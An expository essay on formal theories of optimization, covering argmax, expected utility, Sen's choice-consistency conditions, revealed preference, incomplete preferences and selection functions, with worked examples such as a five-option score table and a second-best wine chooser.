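# Formal accounts of optimizers that do not simply pick the maximum of a score

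## What an optimizer is and what the maximising model assumes

An optimizer is anything that brings about results that are good by some standard, out of many possible results. The word covers things that have little in common on the surface. A route planner compares routes between two addresses and returns the quickest. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on when the room is too cold. Natural selection makes variants that leave more offspring more common, and over many generations it has produced eyes and wings. In a market, buyers and sellers each look after their own interests, and their trades produce prices and a division of goods that no one person chose.

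One proposal is that all four cases hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, whose atoms could be arranged in many ways, hardly any of which make a vehicle that runs. Dovetail is a research group that works on the formal theory of agents, and its reference page *Optimization* describes steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. Both descriptions cover the four cases, but they also seem to cover a bottle cap, which confines water to a small part of the space it could otherwise reach. Hardly anyone wants to call a bottle cap an optimizer. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists it among the hard cases and notes that no accepted formal definition exists.

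Some writers have tried to define optimization exactly. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* counts the states that rank at least as high as the one achieved, with fewer such states meaning more optimization. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a physical system that settles into a few end states from many starting points despite disturbances. In the older and simpler standard model, an agent has a set of options and a score for each, and takes the option with the highest score.

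### Options, payoffs and scores

*Rethinking Optimization* (2025) describes the textbook way to set up an optimization problem. It starts with the variables that can be changed and an objective function f(x) that measures how good each setting of them is. Constraints then rule some settings out. The remaining settings form the solution space X, and the problem is to find the x in X for which f(x) is best.

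More general terms make it easier to see what this recipe assumes. An option is anything an optimizer could choose or produce, and X is the set of options. For the route planner, X is a set of routes. A payoff is what results from an option, and R is the set of payoffs. A route's payoff might be its travel time, or a full description of the journey, including tolls and scenery. A task is a function u from X to R that gives the payoff of each option. If the payoffs are real numbers, with higher numbers better, the task is a score. A route planner's score could be the negative of the travel time. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014) call a task a "context" in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, and they let R be any set.

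Argmax is the operation that takes a score and returns every option with the highest value:

argmax(u) = { x in X : u(x) ≥ u(x′) for every x′ in X }

Argmax returns a set because options can tie. Max returns the highest score itself, not the options that achieve it. With infinitely many options, the argmax set can be empty. For example, if the options are the whole numbers and each one's score is its own value, no number is best. Under the argmax model, an optimizer given any score u ends up with a member of argmax(u).

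### Two definitions that rest on a score

Decision theory studies rational choice, and its orthodox doctrine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is expected utility theory. The options are acts. Each act can lead to several outcomes o, each outcome has a utility U(o), and the expected utility of an act a weights these utilities by how probable the act makes each outcome:

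EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Under the theory, the chooser should perform the act with the highest expected utility, or any one of the best if several tie. The same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but carrying an umbrella, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has utility 0 if it rains, because the walker gets wet, and 10 if it doesn't, because the walker stays dry with free hands. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

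If the walker's order of preference stays the same but the numbers change to 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The theory therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as on their order. The usual explanation of where such numbers come from is a representation theorem, which proves that a chooser whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising some expected utility.

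Expected utility theory in this form concerns how people ought to choose, and it often fails to predict how they do choose. It also doesn't specify the process that produces a choice, so a walker who grabs the umbrella out of habit complies with it just as well as one who calculates the expected utilities.

The other definition is based on a system's internal mechanism. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied when a trained neural network might itself become an optimizer. They count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective, and explicitly represents that objective. A planning algorithm qualifies, as does a learning algorithm, which searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. The bottle cap holds the water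 in, but it does not qualify because its designer did the searching.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search because a test based on behaviour alone would be too easy to pass. For any object, there is an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to everything else, so even a brick scores perfectly on some objective. Requiring search rules out such cases, but they are not sure that search is the right criterion, and they say in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The definition is also looser than argmax in one respect, since the search has to look for high-scoring options but need not find the highest.

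The route planner passes both tests. The thermostat is harder to classify, and Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the internal-search definition excludes things like it. Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. A controller follows one path through the world and cannot go back. A thermostat stores its target temperature but does not search. A plant achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target. A guided missile may contain a simple model of its surroundings and still steer by formula, in which case it is not an optimizer under the internal-search definition.

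This objection seems right about the definition's coverage, but it does not provide a replacement. Demski does not state the distinction formally, and by the end of the essay half suspects that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system. A chess program can be analysed both ways, since it searches through thousands of moves, which is selection, to play one game in which every move counts, which is control.

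Natural selection and markets fit the maximising model no better. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness, but only "to a first approximation", and they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Nature contains no written copy of that objective. Economists assume that people and firms each optimize their own measure of satisfaction, but these aims often conflict, as the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* notes. A market may have no score of its own even if each trader has one. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that markets optimize on two levels, with firms planning quickly and sometimes wrongly while bankruptcy slowly weeds out the ones that plan badly.

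### The seven assumptions

Argmax presupposes seven things about the optimizer and its situation. Ordinary life supplies an exception to each.

1. Fixed options: the set X is complete before the choosing starts, and it stays as it is. Someone looking for work has not heard of most of the jobs she could do, and one of them may come to exist only because she suggests it to an employer.

2. Given score: the optimizer receives u from outside, and u does not change along the way. A donor who ranks charities by their effects may find that new evidence reshuffles the list every few months. *we can do better than argmax*, a post about dividing effort among charitable causes, reckons that picking the top scorer serves global health fairly well but fails where estimates move fast or where nobody yet understands the whole range of possible actions.

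3. Complete ranking: of any two payoffs, one is better or they are exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the life of an ascetic monk and the life of a happy libertine, which may have no true ranking. Calling them equal does not help, because then one extra good dinner would make the libertine's life the better of the two, and it hardly seems to settle the matter. Circles are a separate way to fail. In evolution one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and no three numbers can reproduce that. Yudkowsky concludes that a process going round such a circle is not optimizing.

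4. Only payoff counts: if two options have the same payoff, the optimizer accepts both or neither. A person with two ways of earning the same sum, one of them illegal, does not treat them alike. Nor does a judge in a contest who cares only about having voted for the winner, a case that Hedges and colleagues discuss. Suppose the other two judges both back Ann. Ann wins whatever the third judge does, so both of his votes have the same payoff, and yet only a vote for Ann satisfies him. One can rescue the assumption by writing legality, or the vote itself, into the payoff, at the price of changing what the payoffs were.

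5. Only attainable payoffs count: which payoffs are acceptable depends on which ones are within reach, and not on which options, or how many, lead to them. Take a diner who orders the wine closest to the average price on the list. With bottles at 10, 30 and 40 the average is just under 27 and he orders the one at 30. Add three more bottles at 10 and the average drops to about 18, so he orders one at 10, although the same three prices are on offer as before.

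6. The best is taken: the optimizer does not stop at a lower value when a higher one is available. Another diner always orders the second most expensive wine. Hedges and colleagues, whose example this is, allow that one could invent a preference which makes this choice the maximum, but they regard that as a different account of what causes it.

7. No dependence on path: the result does not depend on where the process began or on what it tried first. A ball released in a valley with several hollows comes to rest in one or another according to where it started. In chess, an early move decides which later moves exist.

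Some optimizers violate only one assumption of the maximising model. A diner who orders the second most expensive wine has a fixed list and a clear score, and differs from argmax only in which option he picks. A thermostat violates several assumptions, because it has no list of options to compare and its earlier actions helped set the temperature it must now correct.

### Five options

A small example makes such differences easy to compare. Let there be five options with these scores:

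| Option | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Argmax returns only A. A satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a threshold, would accept A, B and C if the threshold were 8. A second-best chooser would accept B and C, which share the second-highest score. A random chooser would pick each of the five options with equal probability, so its average score would be 6.4.

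The satisficer and the second-best chooser both accept B, so a single observed choice of B doesn't show which one made it. Removing A separates them, because the satisficer then accepts B and C, while the second-best chooser takes D, whose score of 4 is now the second highest. Argmax also accepts B and C once A is removed. The random chooser might take any of the five options, but so might a chooser that took A 96 times in 100 and each of the others once. Distinguishing those two requires probabilities, which argmax does not include.

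For each kind of optimizer, from the satisficer to the market, we need to find out which of the seven assumptions fails and which formal account can still describe that optimizer.

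## The view that every optimizer can be described as a maximiser

Defenders of the argmax model can accept that ordinary life is full of apparent exceptions to it. On their view, argmax correctly describes an optimizer if there is some score whose highest values match what the optimizer does. The optimizer doesn't need to store a score or search for its highest value. Economists have worked out exactly which patterns of choice can be described this way.

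### Sen's two conditions

Suppose a chooser faces many menus, each a non-empty set of options from a finite set X. For each menu A, a choice rule C gives the non-empty set C(A) of options that the chooser would accept. If the chooser accepts tea when coffee is also available, an observer who doesn't know the chooser's reasons can still infer that tea is at least as good as coffee by the chooser's own standard, provided there is one. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference.

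Two conditions from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen settle whether there is one:

- Alpha: if x is in A, A is a subset of B, and x is in C(B), then x is in C(A).
- Beta: if x and y are both in C(A), A is a subset of B, and y is in C(B), then x is in C(B).

Under alpha, an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options disappear. Under beta, if the chooser accepts two options from a menu, the chooser accepts either both or neither when the menu grows. Choosing by height satisfies both conditions. The tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her class, and if two pupils tie for tallest in a class, either both tie for tallest in the school or neither does.

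Anyone who always takes the top of a ranking obeys both conditions. Conversely, if a choice rule covers every menu and obeys alpha and beta, there is a complete and transitive ranking whose top options on each menu are exactly the ones the chooser accepts. Transitive means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Mark Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* proves this by building the ranking from pairs, where x ranks at least as high as y if the chooser accepts x from {x, y}. The ranking is complete because the chooser accepts something from every pair.

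If the ranking were not transitive, there would be options x, y and z such that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but the chooser rejects x from {x, z}. The contradiction arises when the chooser has to choose from {x, y, z}.

- It can't be x, because alpha would then make x acceptable from {x, z}.
- It can't be y. By alpha the chooser would accept y from {x, y}, where x is acceptable too, and beta would then bring x into the choice from all three.
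- It can't be z, because the same reasoning would bring in y.

That leaves nothing, but the chooser has to accept something, so the ranking must be transitive after all.

The ranking also has to reproduce the choices from larger menus. If the chooser accepts x from A, then by alpha it accepts x from every pair {x, y} with y in A, so x ranks at least as high as everything in A. Conversely, suppose x ranks at least as high as everything in A, and let y be any option the chooser accepts from A. The chooser accepts y from {x, y} by alpha, and it accepts x from {x, y} because x ranks at least as high as y, so by beta it also accepts x from A.

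When X is finite, Dean easily turns the ranking into a score by adding the options one at a time. A new option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. One that beats all the earlier ones gets a number above the highest, one that loses to them all gets a number below the lowest, and any other gets a number halfway between its neighbours' numbers.

This result shows that the maximising model rules out nearly all possible patterns of choice. Five options make 31 menus, and there are about 310 billion ways to pick one option from each. Only 120 of those ways, one for each strict ranking of the five options, consist of always picking the highest-ranked option on the menu. An observer who accepts the model and has seen the choices from all ten pairs can predict the choices from all 16 larger menus.

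The theorem requires the observer to have seen choices from at least every menu of two or three options. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. If those are the only three menus observed, alpha and beta hold trivially, because no menu contains another and the chooser never accepts two options at once. But no transitive ranking fits these choices. Less complete data require a stricter test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a chain of observed choices leads from x down to y, the chooser must never accept y from a menu while rejecting x.

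A harder problem is that observers usually see only the option someone chose, not the others they would have been equally happy to choose. Any behaviour therefore fits a ranking in which all options tie. Economists who study shoppers rule out this ranking by assuming that near any basket of goods there is always a slightly different one the shopper would prefer. Any basket cheaper than the one she bought must then be worse, because otherwise she could have afforded something better than what she bought. This makes the maximising model testable again, but only with an assumption about what shoppers want.

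### What the theorem for risky choices adds

A ranking gives the order of the options but not the distances between them. Scores of 10, 9 and 4 lead to the same choices as scores of 3, 2 and 1. Expected utility depends on the distances, so changing them can reverse the decision about the umbrella. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that choices between lotteries can determine these distances.

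A lottery L gives each outcome o a probability L(o). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns a chooser whose ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and meets two further axioms:

- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if a p chance of L and a 1 − p chance of N is at least as good as a p chance of M and a 1 − p chance of N, for every lottery N and every p above 0.

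For such a chooser there is a utility function U on outcomes such that

L is at least as good as M if and only if Σ L(o) · U(o) ≥ Σ M(o) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The zero point and the unit of U are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but nothing else about it is.

The proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every outcome o in between is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and U(o) is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, each outcome inside a larger lottery can be replaced with its equivalent lottery. This reduces the larger lottery to one between the best and worst outcomes, where the probability of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility.

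If the walker's utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 10 for staying dry with free hands, he values carrying it exactly as much as a coin toss between the other two outcomes. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, he values carrying it only as much as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of staying dry with free hands and a two-in-three chance of getting wet. He can have either preference without thinking in numbers.

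A choice rule for lotteries that obeys alpha and beta already supplies a complete and transitive ranking, so the theorem adds continuity and independence. Independence is the more doubtful of the two. A parent with one sweet and two children may think it equally good for either child to have it, yet prefer tossing a coin to simply handing it over. Independence requires the coin toss to be exactly as good as giving the sweet to either child. Defenders of the theorem usually answer that the parent cares about fairness, so "she got it after a fair toss" and "she got it because I picked her" are different outcomes. The same answer is available for choices without risk, where its effect is easier to see.

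### Which rules pass

Some choosers that look like exceptions are in fact maximisers. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 that settles for the best available option when nothing reaches 8 is maximising the smaller of the option's score and 8. In the five-option example, this puts A, B and C level at 8, with D at 4 and E at 0. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) shows that even a switch between two goals can fit a single ranking. For example, someone might take the most comfortable flat on offer if it is comfortable enough, and otherwise take the cheapest. He always takes the highest available flat in a ranking that lists the sufficiently comfortable flats first, in order of comfort, and then the rest in order of price, cheapest first.

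The second-best chooser violates alpha. Given options scored 10, 9 and 4, it picks the 9. When the 10 is removed, it picks the 4, although alpha requires it to still accept the 9. No ranking of the options, whether by price, taste or anything else, can reproduce these choices.

Kalai and colleagues propose a way to measure how far such a rule is from maximising. They count the fewest rankings that will do if every choice has to be the top of at least one of them. For a diner who always orders the second most expensive of the wines on offer, with bottles at 40, 30, 20 and 10, two rankings are enough:

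- 30, 40, 10, 20
- 20, 10, 40, 30

When all four bottles are available, the second-best chooser orders the one priced at 30, which tops the first ranking. If that bottle runs out, he orders the one priced at 20, which tops the second ranking. For N options, he needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, so ten are enough for a list of a thousand wines. Almost every possible rule needs N − 1 rankings when N is large. By this measure, the second-best chooser is much closer to a maximiser than an arbitrary rule is.

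Counting the rankings needed to reproduce a rule can mislead, though, because a high count shows only that rankings are a poor way to describe the rule. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale follows a simple rule, but Kalai and colleagues prove that reproducing it for N candidates takes more than N − 6√N rankings, which is more than 9,400 when N is 10,000. They suggest that the voter is better understood as balancing two opposite concerns in every choice, and they admit that counting rankings is crude.

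A chooser who accepts anything within 1 of the best score fails in a different way. From {9, 10} they accept both options, but from {9, 10, 10.5} they accept only 10 and 10.5. This violates beta, because two options that were both acceptable in the smaller set must be accepted or rejected together in the larger one. The chooser does obey alpha, because removing options cannot raise the best available score. Someone who can't taste small differences in sweetness would choose this way among cups of tea.

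This failure departs less from the maximising model. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) discusses a condition called gamma, under which an option that the chooser accepts from each of two menus is also acceptable when the menus are combined. Alpha and gamma both hold exactly when the choices fit some relation between pairs of options, which need not be transitive. Here the relation is "at most 1 below", which holds between 9 and 10 and between 10 and 10.5, but not between 9 and 10.5. The chooser accepts any option that is at most 1 below every other option on the menu, and maximising a score could never produce the same choices.

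Limited attention can also produce failures of alpha. Dean remarks that the bottle he buys in a large wine shop is almost certainly not his favourite of those on sale, because he hasn't looked at them all. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, obtains a theory of satisficing by weakening alpha, and shows that this amounts to dropping the assumption that choosers fully perceive their own preferences among the options. A defender of argmax can therefore say that the wine buyer may well have a ranking, but not that he maximises it.

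### Enlarging the outcomes

The defender can still reply that ordering a wine has more than one result. Someone who takes the 9 when there is a 10 on the list does something different from someone who takes the 9 when it is the best on the list. So let an outcome be a pair (x, A), which records both the option and the menu it came from, and define

V(x, A) = 1 if x is in C(A), and 0 if it is not.

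For any menu A, the options with the highest V are exactly those in C(A). For the second-best chooser, V takes these values:

| Menu | V of 10 | V of 9 | V of 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 9, 4} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| {10, 9} | 0 | 1 | not on menu | 9 |
| {10, 4} | 0 | not on menu | 1 | 4 |
| {9, 4} | not on menu | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The construction works for every rule that accepts at least one option from each menu. It uses the same method that can give a brick a perfect score on some objective, but applies it to a whole pattern of choices.

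The mathematics is correct, and when there are finitely many options, the scores can be whole numbers. This answers people who would rather do without scores and sometimes object that a real number can take infinitely many digits to write down. With five options, there are 80 pairs of an option and a menu that contains it, and the score V only has to assign 0 or 1 to each pair.

V has no predictive use, because the choices must be known before anyone can write it down. An observer who has seen the choices from 30 of the 31 menus can't use V to predict the last one, and adding a sixth option creates 32 new menus on which V has no values. Alpha and beta can't fail any more either, because they compare what happens to the same outcome on different menus, and now no outcome occurs on more than one. All 310 billion ways to choose among five options count as maximising.

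Other ways of enlarging the outcomes do better because they make predictions that can be tested. Kalai and colleagues recall Sen's example of a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps because he doesn't want to look greedy. Suppose his utility is the size of the slice minus a large penalty for taking the biggest one in front of other people. This utility fits every choice the table fits, and it also predicts that he will take the biggest slice when he is alone in the kitchen. If he still takes the second-largest there, the explanation is wrong. Hedges and colleagues leave a similar question open about the wine drinker, who may be following a habit or acting on good reasons that only a wider view of his situation would reveal.

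Another case that Kalai and colleagues discuss comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A customer orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. This violates alpha. His choices make sense if he takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen and only trusts a good kitchen with steak. One can test this explanation too, since a good review should make him order steak even when the menu has no frog's legs.

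In both examples the extra feature, an audience or a good kitchen, can change while the menu stays the same, so these explanations, unlike V, can turn out to be false. Sometimes the extra feature is who chooses. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including the identity of the chooser. For example, a guest may be glad to end up in the most comfortable chair but unwilling to take it for himself.

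Sen (1993) had argued in an earlier paper, *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. If that is right, critics can't show from the choices alone that the guest with the cake is irrational, or even that he isn't maximising something, nor can defenders show that he is, except in the sense in which everyone is maximising.

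### Incomplete preferences

Some choosers leave options unranked because they find them too different to compare, as with the monk and the libertine. Let A be the libertine's life with the extra good dinner, B the same life without it, and C the monk's life, so that A ranks above B and C has no rank relative to either. Hedges and colleagues analyse such a case by letting the chooser accept any option not known to be worse than another available option. The chooser then accepts both B and C from {B, C}, but only A and C from {A, B, C}. Adding A rules out B but not C, so beta fails and no score can reproduce these choices, as with the chooser who was content with anything within 1 of the best.

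Such gaps can arise without confusion because, as Sen points out, people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Hedges and colleagues note that a group can also have incomplete preferences, even if each member's are complete, when it ranks one option above another only if its members agree. This suggests keeping part of the maximising model but using several rankings instead of one. For example, the rankings C, A, B and A, B, C have only the placing of A above B in common. A chooser who accepts whatever comes top in at least one of them makes exactly the choices just described.

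The usual argument that a rational chooser must have one complete ranking is that others could exploit a chooser without one. The argument is strongest against circular preferences. *Rationality*, a text on behavioural economics, describes someone with 20 dollars and an item C, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He now has C again but only 17 dollars, and a trader can repeat the swaps to take the rest of his money.

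The trader needs a different method to exploit someone with incomplete preferences. If people could swap the three lives described earlier, someone who started with A would accept the trader's offer of C, since C is no worse than A. He would then accept B in exchange for C, since B is no worse than C. But B is worse than A, so he would pay to get A back. If he did, the trader could begin again.

But his preferences did not require him to accept the first two swaps. The man with circular preferences prefers what he gets at every step, whereas this man merely has no objection to it. If he keeps what he has unless someone offers him something better, he never gives up A. If he refuses anything worse than an option he has already given up, he may swap A for C but will then turn down B. Neither policy requires him to decide how the monk's life compares with the libertine's.

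Both policies make his choices depend on his past, which the argmax model does not allow. Under the second policy, he turns down B if he once had A, but may accept it if he started with C. A defender of completeness can answer that a man who swaps A for C and then refuses B acts as if he ranked C above B. That ranking fits this one history, but his choices from a different starting point can fit a different ranking. To stay safe from the trader, he needs to remember what he gave up, which is much less than having a complete ranking in advance.

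The exploitation argument also conflicts with the freedom to include more detail in what counts as an outcome. If "C after three swaps" counts as a different outcome from "C at the start", then even the man who is three dollars poorer has maximised something, and his preferences no longer form a circle. The trader's profit counts against him only if the two outcomes are the same apart from the money. So anyone who uses the argument to show that optimizers need a ranking must first say which differences between outcomes count, and neither Sen's conditions nor the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can determine that.

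## Optimizers as rules from tasks to acceptable options

Defenders of the maximising model keep argmax and explain apparent exceptions by changing the outcomes. Another approach is to keep the outcomes and replace argmax with a different rule. Argmax takes a score and returns a set of options, as do many other functions. Escardó and Oliva (2010), in *Selection functions, bar recursion and backward induction*, built a general theory of such functions for use in logic and in games with several rounds. Hedges and colleagues adapted it for economics in 2014. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Game Theory without Argmax*, applied it to the theory of agents and defined an optimizer as any function of this kind.

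### The type of argmax

A function's type states what goes in and what comes out. A task has the type X → R, because an option goes in and a payoff comes out. With argmax, a whole task goes in and a set of options comes out, so its type is

(X → R) → P(X)

where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Argmax needs payoffs that are real numbers. A selection function is any function of this type, whatever its payoffs are. Argmin, which returns the options with the lowest score, is one. It is the standard example in *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025), a design for a programming language in which a computation receives a loss function and picks an element accordingly.

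Since R can be any set, the payoffs no longer need a complete ranking. Suppose each route's payoff is a pair of travel time and toll, and the three routes take 40 minutes with a £5 toll, 50 minutes with no toll, and 55 minutes with a £2 toll. One selection function rejects a route exactly when another is at least as good in both respects and better in one, so it accepts the 40-minute and 50-minute routes. Another compares times and uses tolls only to break ties, so it accepts only the 40-minute route.

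A quantifier has the type (X → R) → P(R). It takes a task and returns the acceptable payoffs, as max returns the highest score. The name comes from logic, where "there is" is a quantifier. It takes a yes or no for each route, for example, and returns a single yes or no for whether any route takes under an hour. Escardó and Oliva's original quantifiers and selection functions return a single value rather than a set, and a selection function ε belongs to a quantifier φ if φ(u) = u(ε(u)) for every task u. A selection function for "there is" returns a route under an hour if one exists and any route otherwise, so timing that one route answers the question. Hedges (2015), in *The selection monad as a CPS translation*, recommends selection functions wherever the option is more interesting than the payoff. For example, a traveller usually wants to know which route takes under an hour, not just whether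 one exists.

Hedges and colleagues let both kinds of function return sets, to allow for ties, and replaced the equation with a condition called attainment. A selection function ε attains a quantifier φ if every acceptable option has an acceptable payoff:

if x is in ε(u), then u(x) is in φ(u).

Argmax attains max, but some quantifiers cannot be attained by any selection function that always accepts at least one option. Escardó and Oliva count the integral, a kind of average, as a quantifier. In the five-option example, the average score is 6.4, but no option scores 6.4. Hedges and colleagues mention someone who would call a million dollars a good outcome but has no move that leads to it.

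### Other rules for the five options

The five options A to E score 10, 9, 9, 4 and 0, and argmax accepts only A.

Nardo's satisficer accepts every option that scores at least as high as an anchor, rather than using a numerical threshold. The anchor is itself one of the options, such as doing nothing or a plan that a human has approved. With D as the anchor, the satisficer accepts A, B, C and D. It always accepts at least one option, because the anchor qualifies, whereas a satisficer with a threshold of 8 accepts nothing when every score is below 8.

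A satisficer can also have several anchors and accept only options that do at least as well as all of them. With B and D as anchors, it accepts A, B and C. If every option is an anchor, it accepts only the options that nothing beats, as argmax does. Adding anchors therefore leads from satisficing to maximising, which are two ends of one family of rules.

Another of Nardo's rules accepts options that do better than average. If all five options have equal weight and an option must score at least 6.4, the rule accepts A, B and C. The second-best chooser accepts nothing if all the options tie, because there is no second-highest score. Nardo treats an empty set as a failure of the model, since anything the chooser does would refute the model. In a 2016 doctoral thesis, Hedges interprets the chooser in this case as a program that crashes or never finishes.

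A selection function may also ignore the task. Nardo calls such a rule a rock, and uses it for things that are not agents and for simple players who always cooperate or always defect. One example is the rule that accepts B whatever the scores are. B scores 9 here, but the rule would also accept it with a score of 0.

### What the rule may depend on

These rules differ in which of the seven assumptions they drop. Two of the assumptions now have exact definitions.

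Only payoff counts, for a selection function ε, if for every task u

x in ε(u) and u(x) = u(x′) together imply x′ in ε(u).

*Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) calls such a selection function closed, and Nardo calls it consequentialist. The rule that always accepts B is not closed, because it rejects C, which has the same score as B.

The other definition concerns attainable payoffs. Write Im(u) for the set of payoffs that at least one option achieves in the task u. A quantifier φ is context-independent if for all tasks u and v

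Im(u) = Im(v) implies φ(u) = φ(v).

For a selection function, let φ(u) be the payoffs of the options it accepts. The second-best chooser is context-independent because the attainable payoffs alone determine which payoff is second-highest.

For the anchored satisficer, which payoffs are acceptable depends on more than which payoffs are attainable. If A and D swap scores, the attainable payoffs are still 10, 9, 4 and 0, but the anchor now scores 10, so payoffs of 9 and 4 are no longer acceptable. The same is true of the better-than-average rule. Two tasks can both have attainable payoffs of 10, 4 and 0 but different averages. With scores of 10, 10, 10, 4 and 0, the average is 6.8 and only 10 is acceptable. With scores of 10, 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 2.8 and 4 is acceptable as well.

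| Rule | Accepts | Only payoff counts | Only attainable payoffs count | The best is taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | A | yes | yes | yes |
| Satisficer, threshold 8 | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Satisficer, anchored at D | A, B, C, D | yes | no | no |
| Better than average | A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Second-best | B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Always B | B | no | no | no |

The threshold satisficer and the better-than-average rule accept the same options on this task but violate different assumptions, so a single task can't show which assumptions an optimizer satisfies.

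Hedges and colleagues prove that context-independent quantifiers are exactly the ones that work by looking at the attainable payoffs and applying a fixed rule to them. If there are at least as many options as payoffs, φ is context-independent if and only if there is a function f, from sets of payoffs to sets of payoffs, such that

φ(u) = f(Im(u)) for every task u.

If there is such an f, two tasks with the same attainable payoffs have the same acceptable payoffs. For the converse, let S be any non-empty set of payoffs. There are enough options to give each payoff in S its own option, and any options left over can share one of those payoffs. This gives a task u_S whose attainable payoffs are exactly S. Define f(S) as φ(u_S). For any task u, let S be Im(u). Then u and u_S have the same attainable payoffs, so φ(u) = φ(u_S) = f(S) by context-independence.

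The condition on the number of options guarantees that every non-empty set S is attainable in some task. With two options and three payoffs, no task makes all three payoffs attainable, so φ does not determine the value of f for that set. The equation holds whatever value f is given there, so the condition is needed only to make f unique on non-empty sets.

If the optimizer always accepts something, f is the kind of choice rule that Sen's conditions cover, except that its menus contain payoffs instead of options. The conditions therefore apply to the second-best chooser, which fails alpha. They don't apply in the same way to the anchored satisficer, because its choice from a given menu of payoffs depends on which payoff belongs to the anchor.

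### Choosers who care about the option

Sometimes the options and the payoffs are the same set, so that a task turns each option into an option. A fixed point of the task is an option that it leaves unchanged. The fixed-point chooser follows the rule

fix(u) = { x in X : u(x) = x }, or all of X if there is no such x.

Let the options be the real numbers and the task be the sine function. The sine of 0 is 0, so 0 is a fixed point. The sine of π is also 0, not π, so π is not a fixed point. The chooser therefore accepts 0 and rejects π, even though both have the same payoff.

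The judge who only wants to vote for the winner is a fixed-point chooser. His options are votes for Ann or for Bob, and the payoff is the winner. If the other two judges disagree, whoever he votes for wins, so both votes are fixed points and he accepts either. If both others back Ann, only a vote for Ann is a fixed point. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues point out that changing the voting rule can leave him with no fixed point. If the contestant with fewer votes wins and the other judges disagree, whoever he votes for loses. Neither vote can satisfy him, so his choice rule accepts both.

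The judge's quantifier captures almost none of this. When only Ann can win, his only acceptable payoff is Ann, and when either candidate can win, both are acceptable. Someone who didn't care who won would have the same quantifier. The judge doesn't care who wins either, but he does care about voting for the winner, and the quantifier leaves that out. Hedges describes an opposite character, the punk, who wants to vote for anyone except the winner. If the other judges both back Ann, the judge votes for Ann and the punk votes for Bob, but Ann wins either way. Suppose the punk, like the judge, accepts either vote when neither can satisfy him. Then the two have the same acceptable payoffs in every task, even though they vote differently whenever the other judges agree.

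A selection function can therefore carry more information than the quantifier derived from it. One can try to recover the selection function by accepting every option whose payoff is acceptable. For the rule that always accepts B, the acceptable payoff in the five-option example is 9, so this method accepts B and C. In general, it accepts every option that was originally accepted, plus any option that ties with one of them. It adds nothing exactly when acceptability depends only on payoff, as Hedges and colleagues proved in 2015. Converting a quantifier to a selection function and back removes only the unattainable payoffs, such as the million dollars that no move can bring.

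In a very small case, we can count how many selection functions each condition excludes. With two options, and winning and losing as the only payoffs, there are four tasks, and in each the optimizer can accept either option or both. That makes 3⁴ = 81 selection functions that always accept something. If only payoff counts, the optimizer must accept both options in the two tasks where they tie, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9. Three of these are context-independent. One accepts wins whenever it can, one accepts losses whenever it can, and one accepts everything. If indifference counts as a ranking, all three maximise something, so the maximising model covers 3 of the 81 selection functions in this case.

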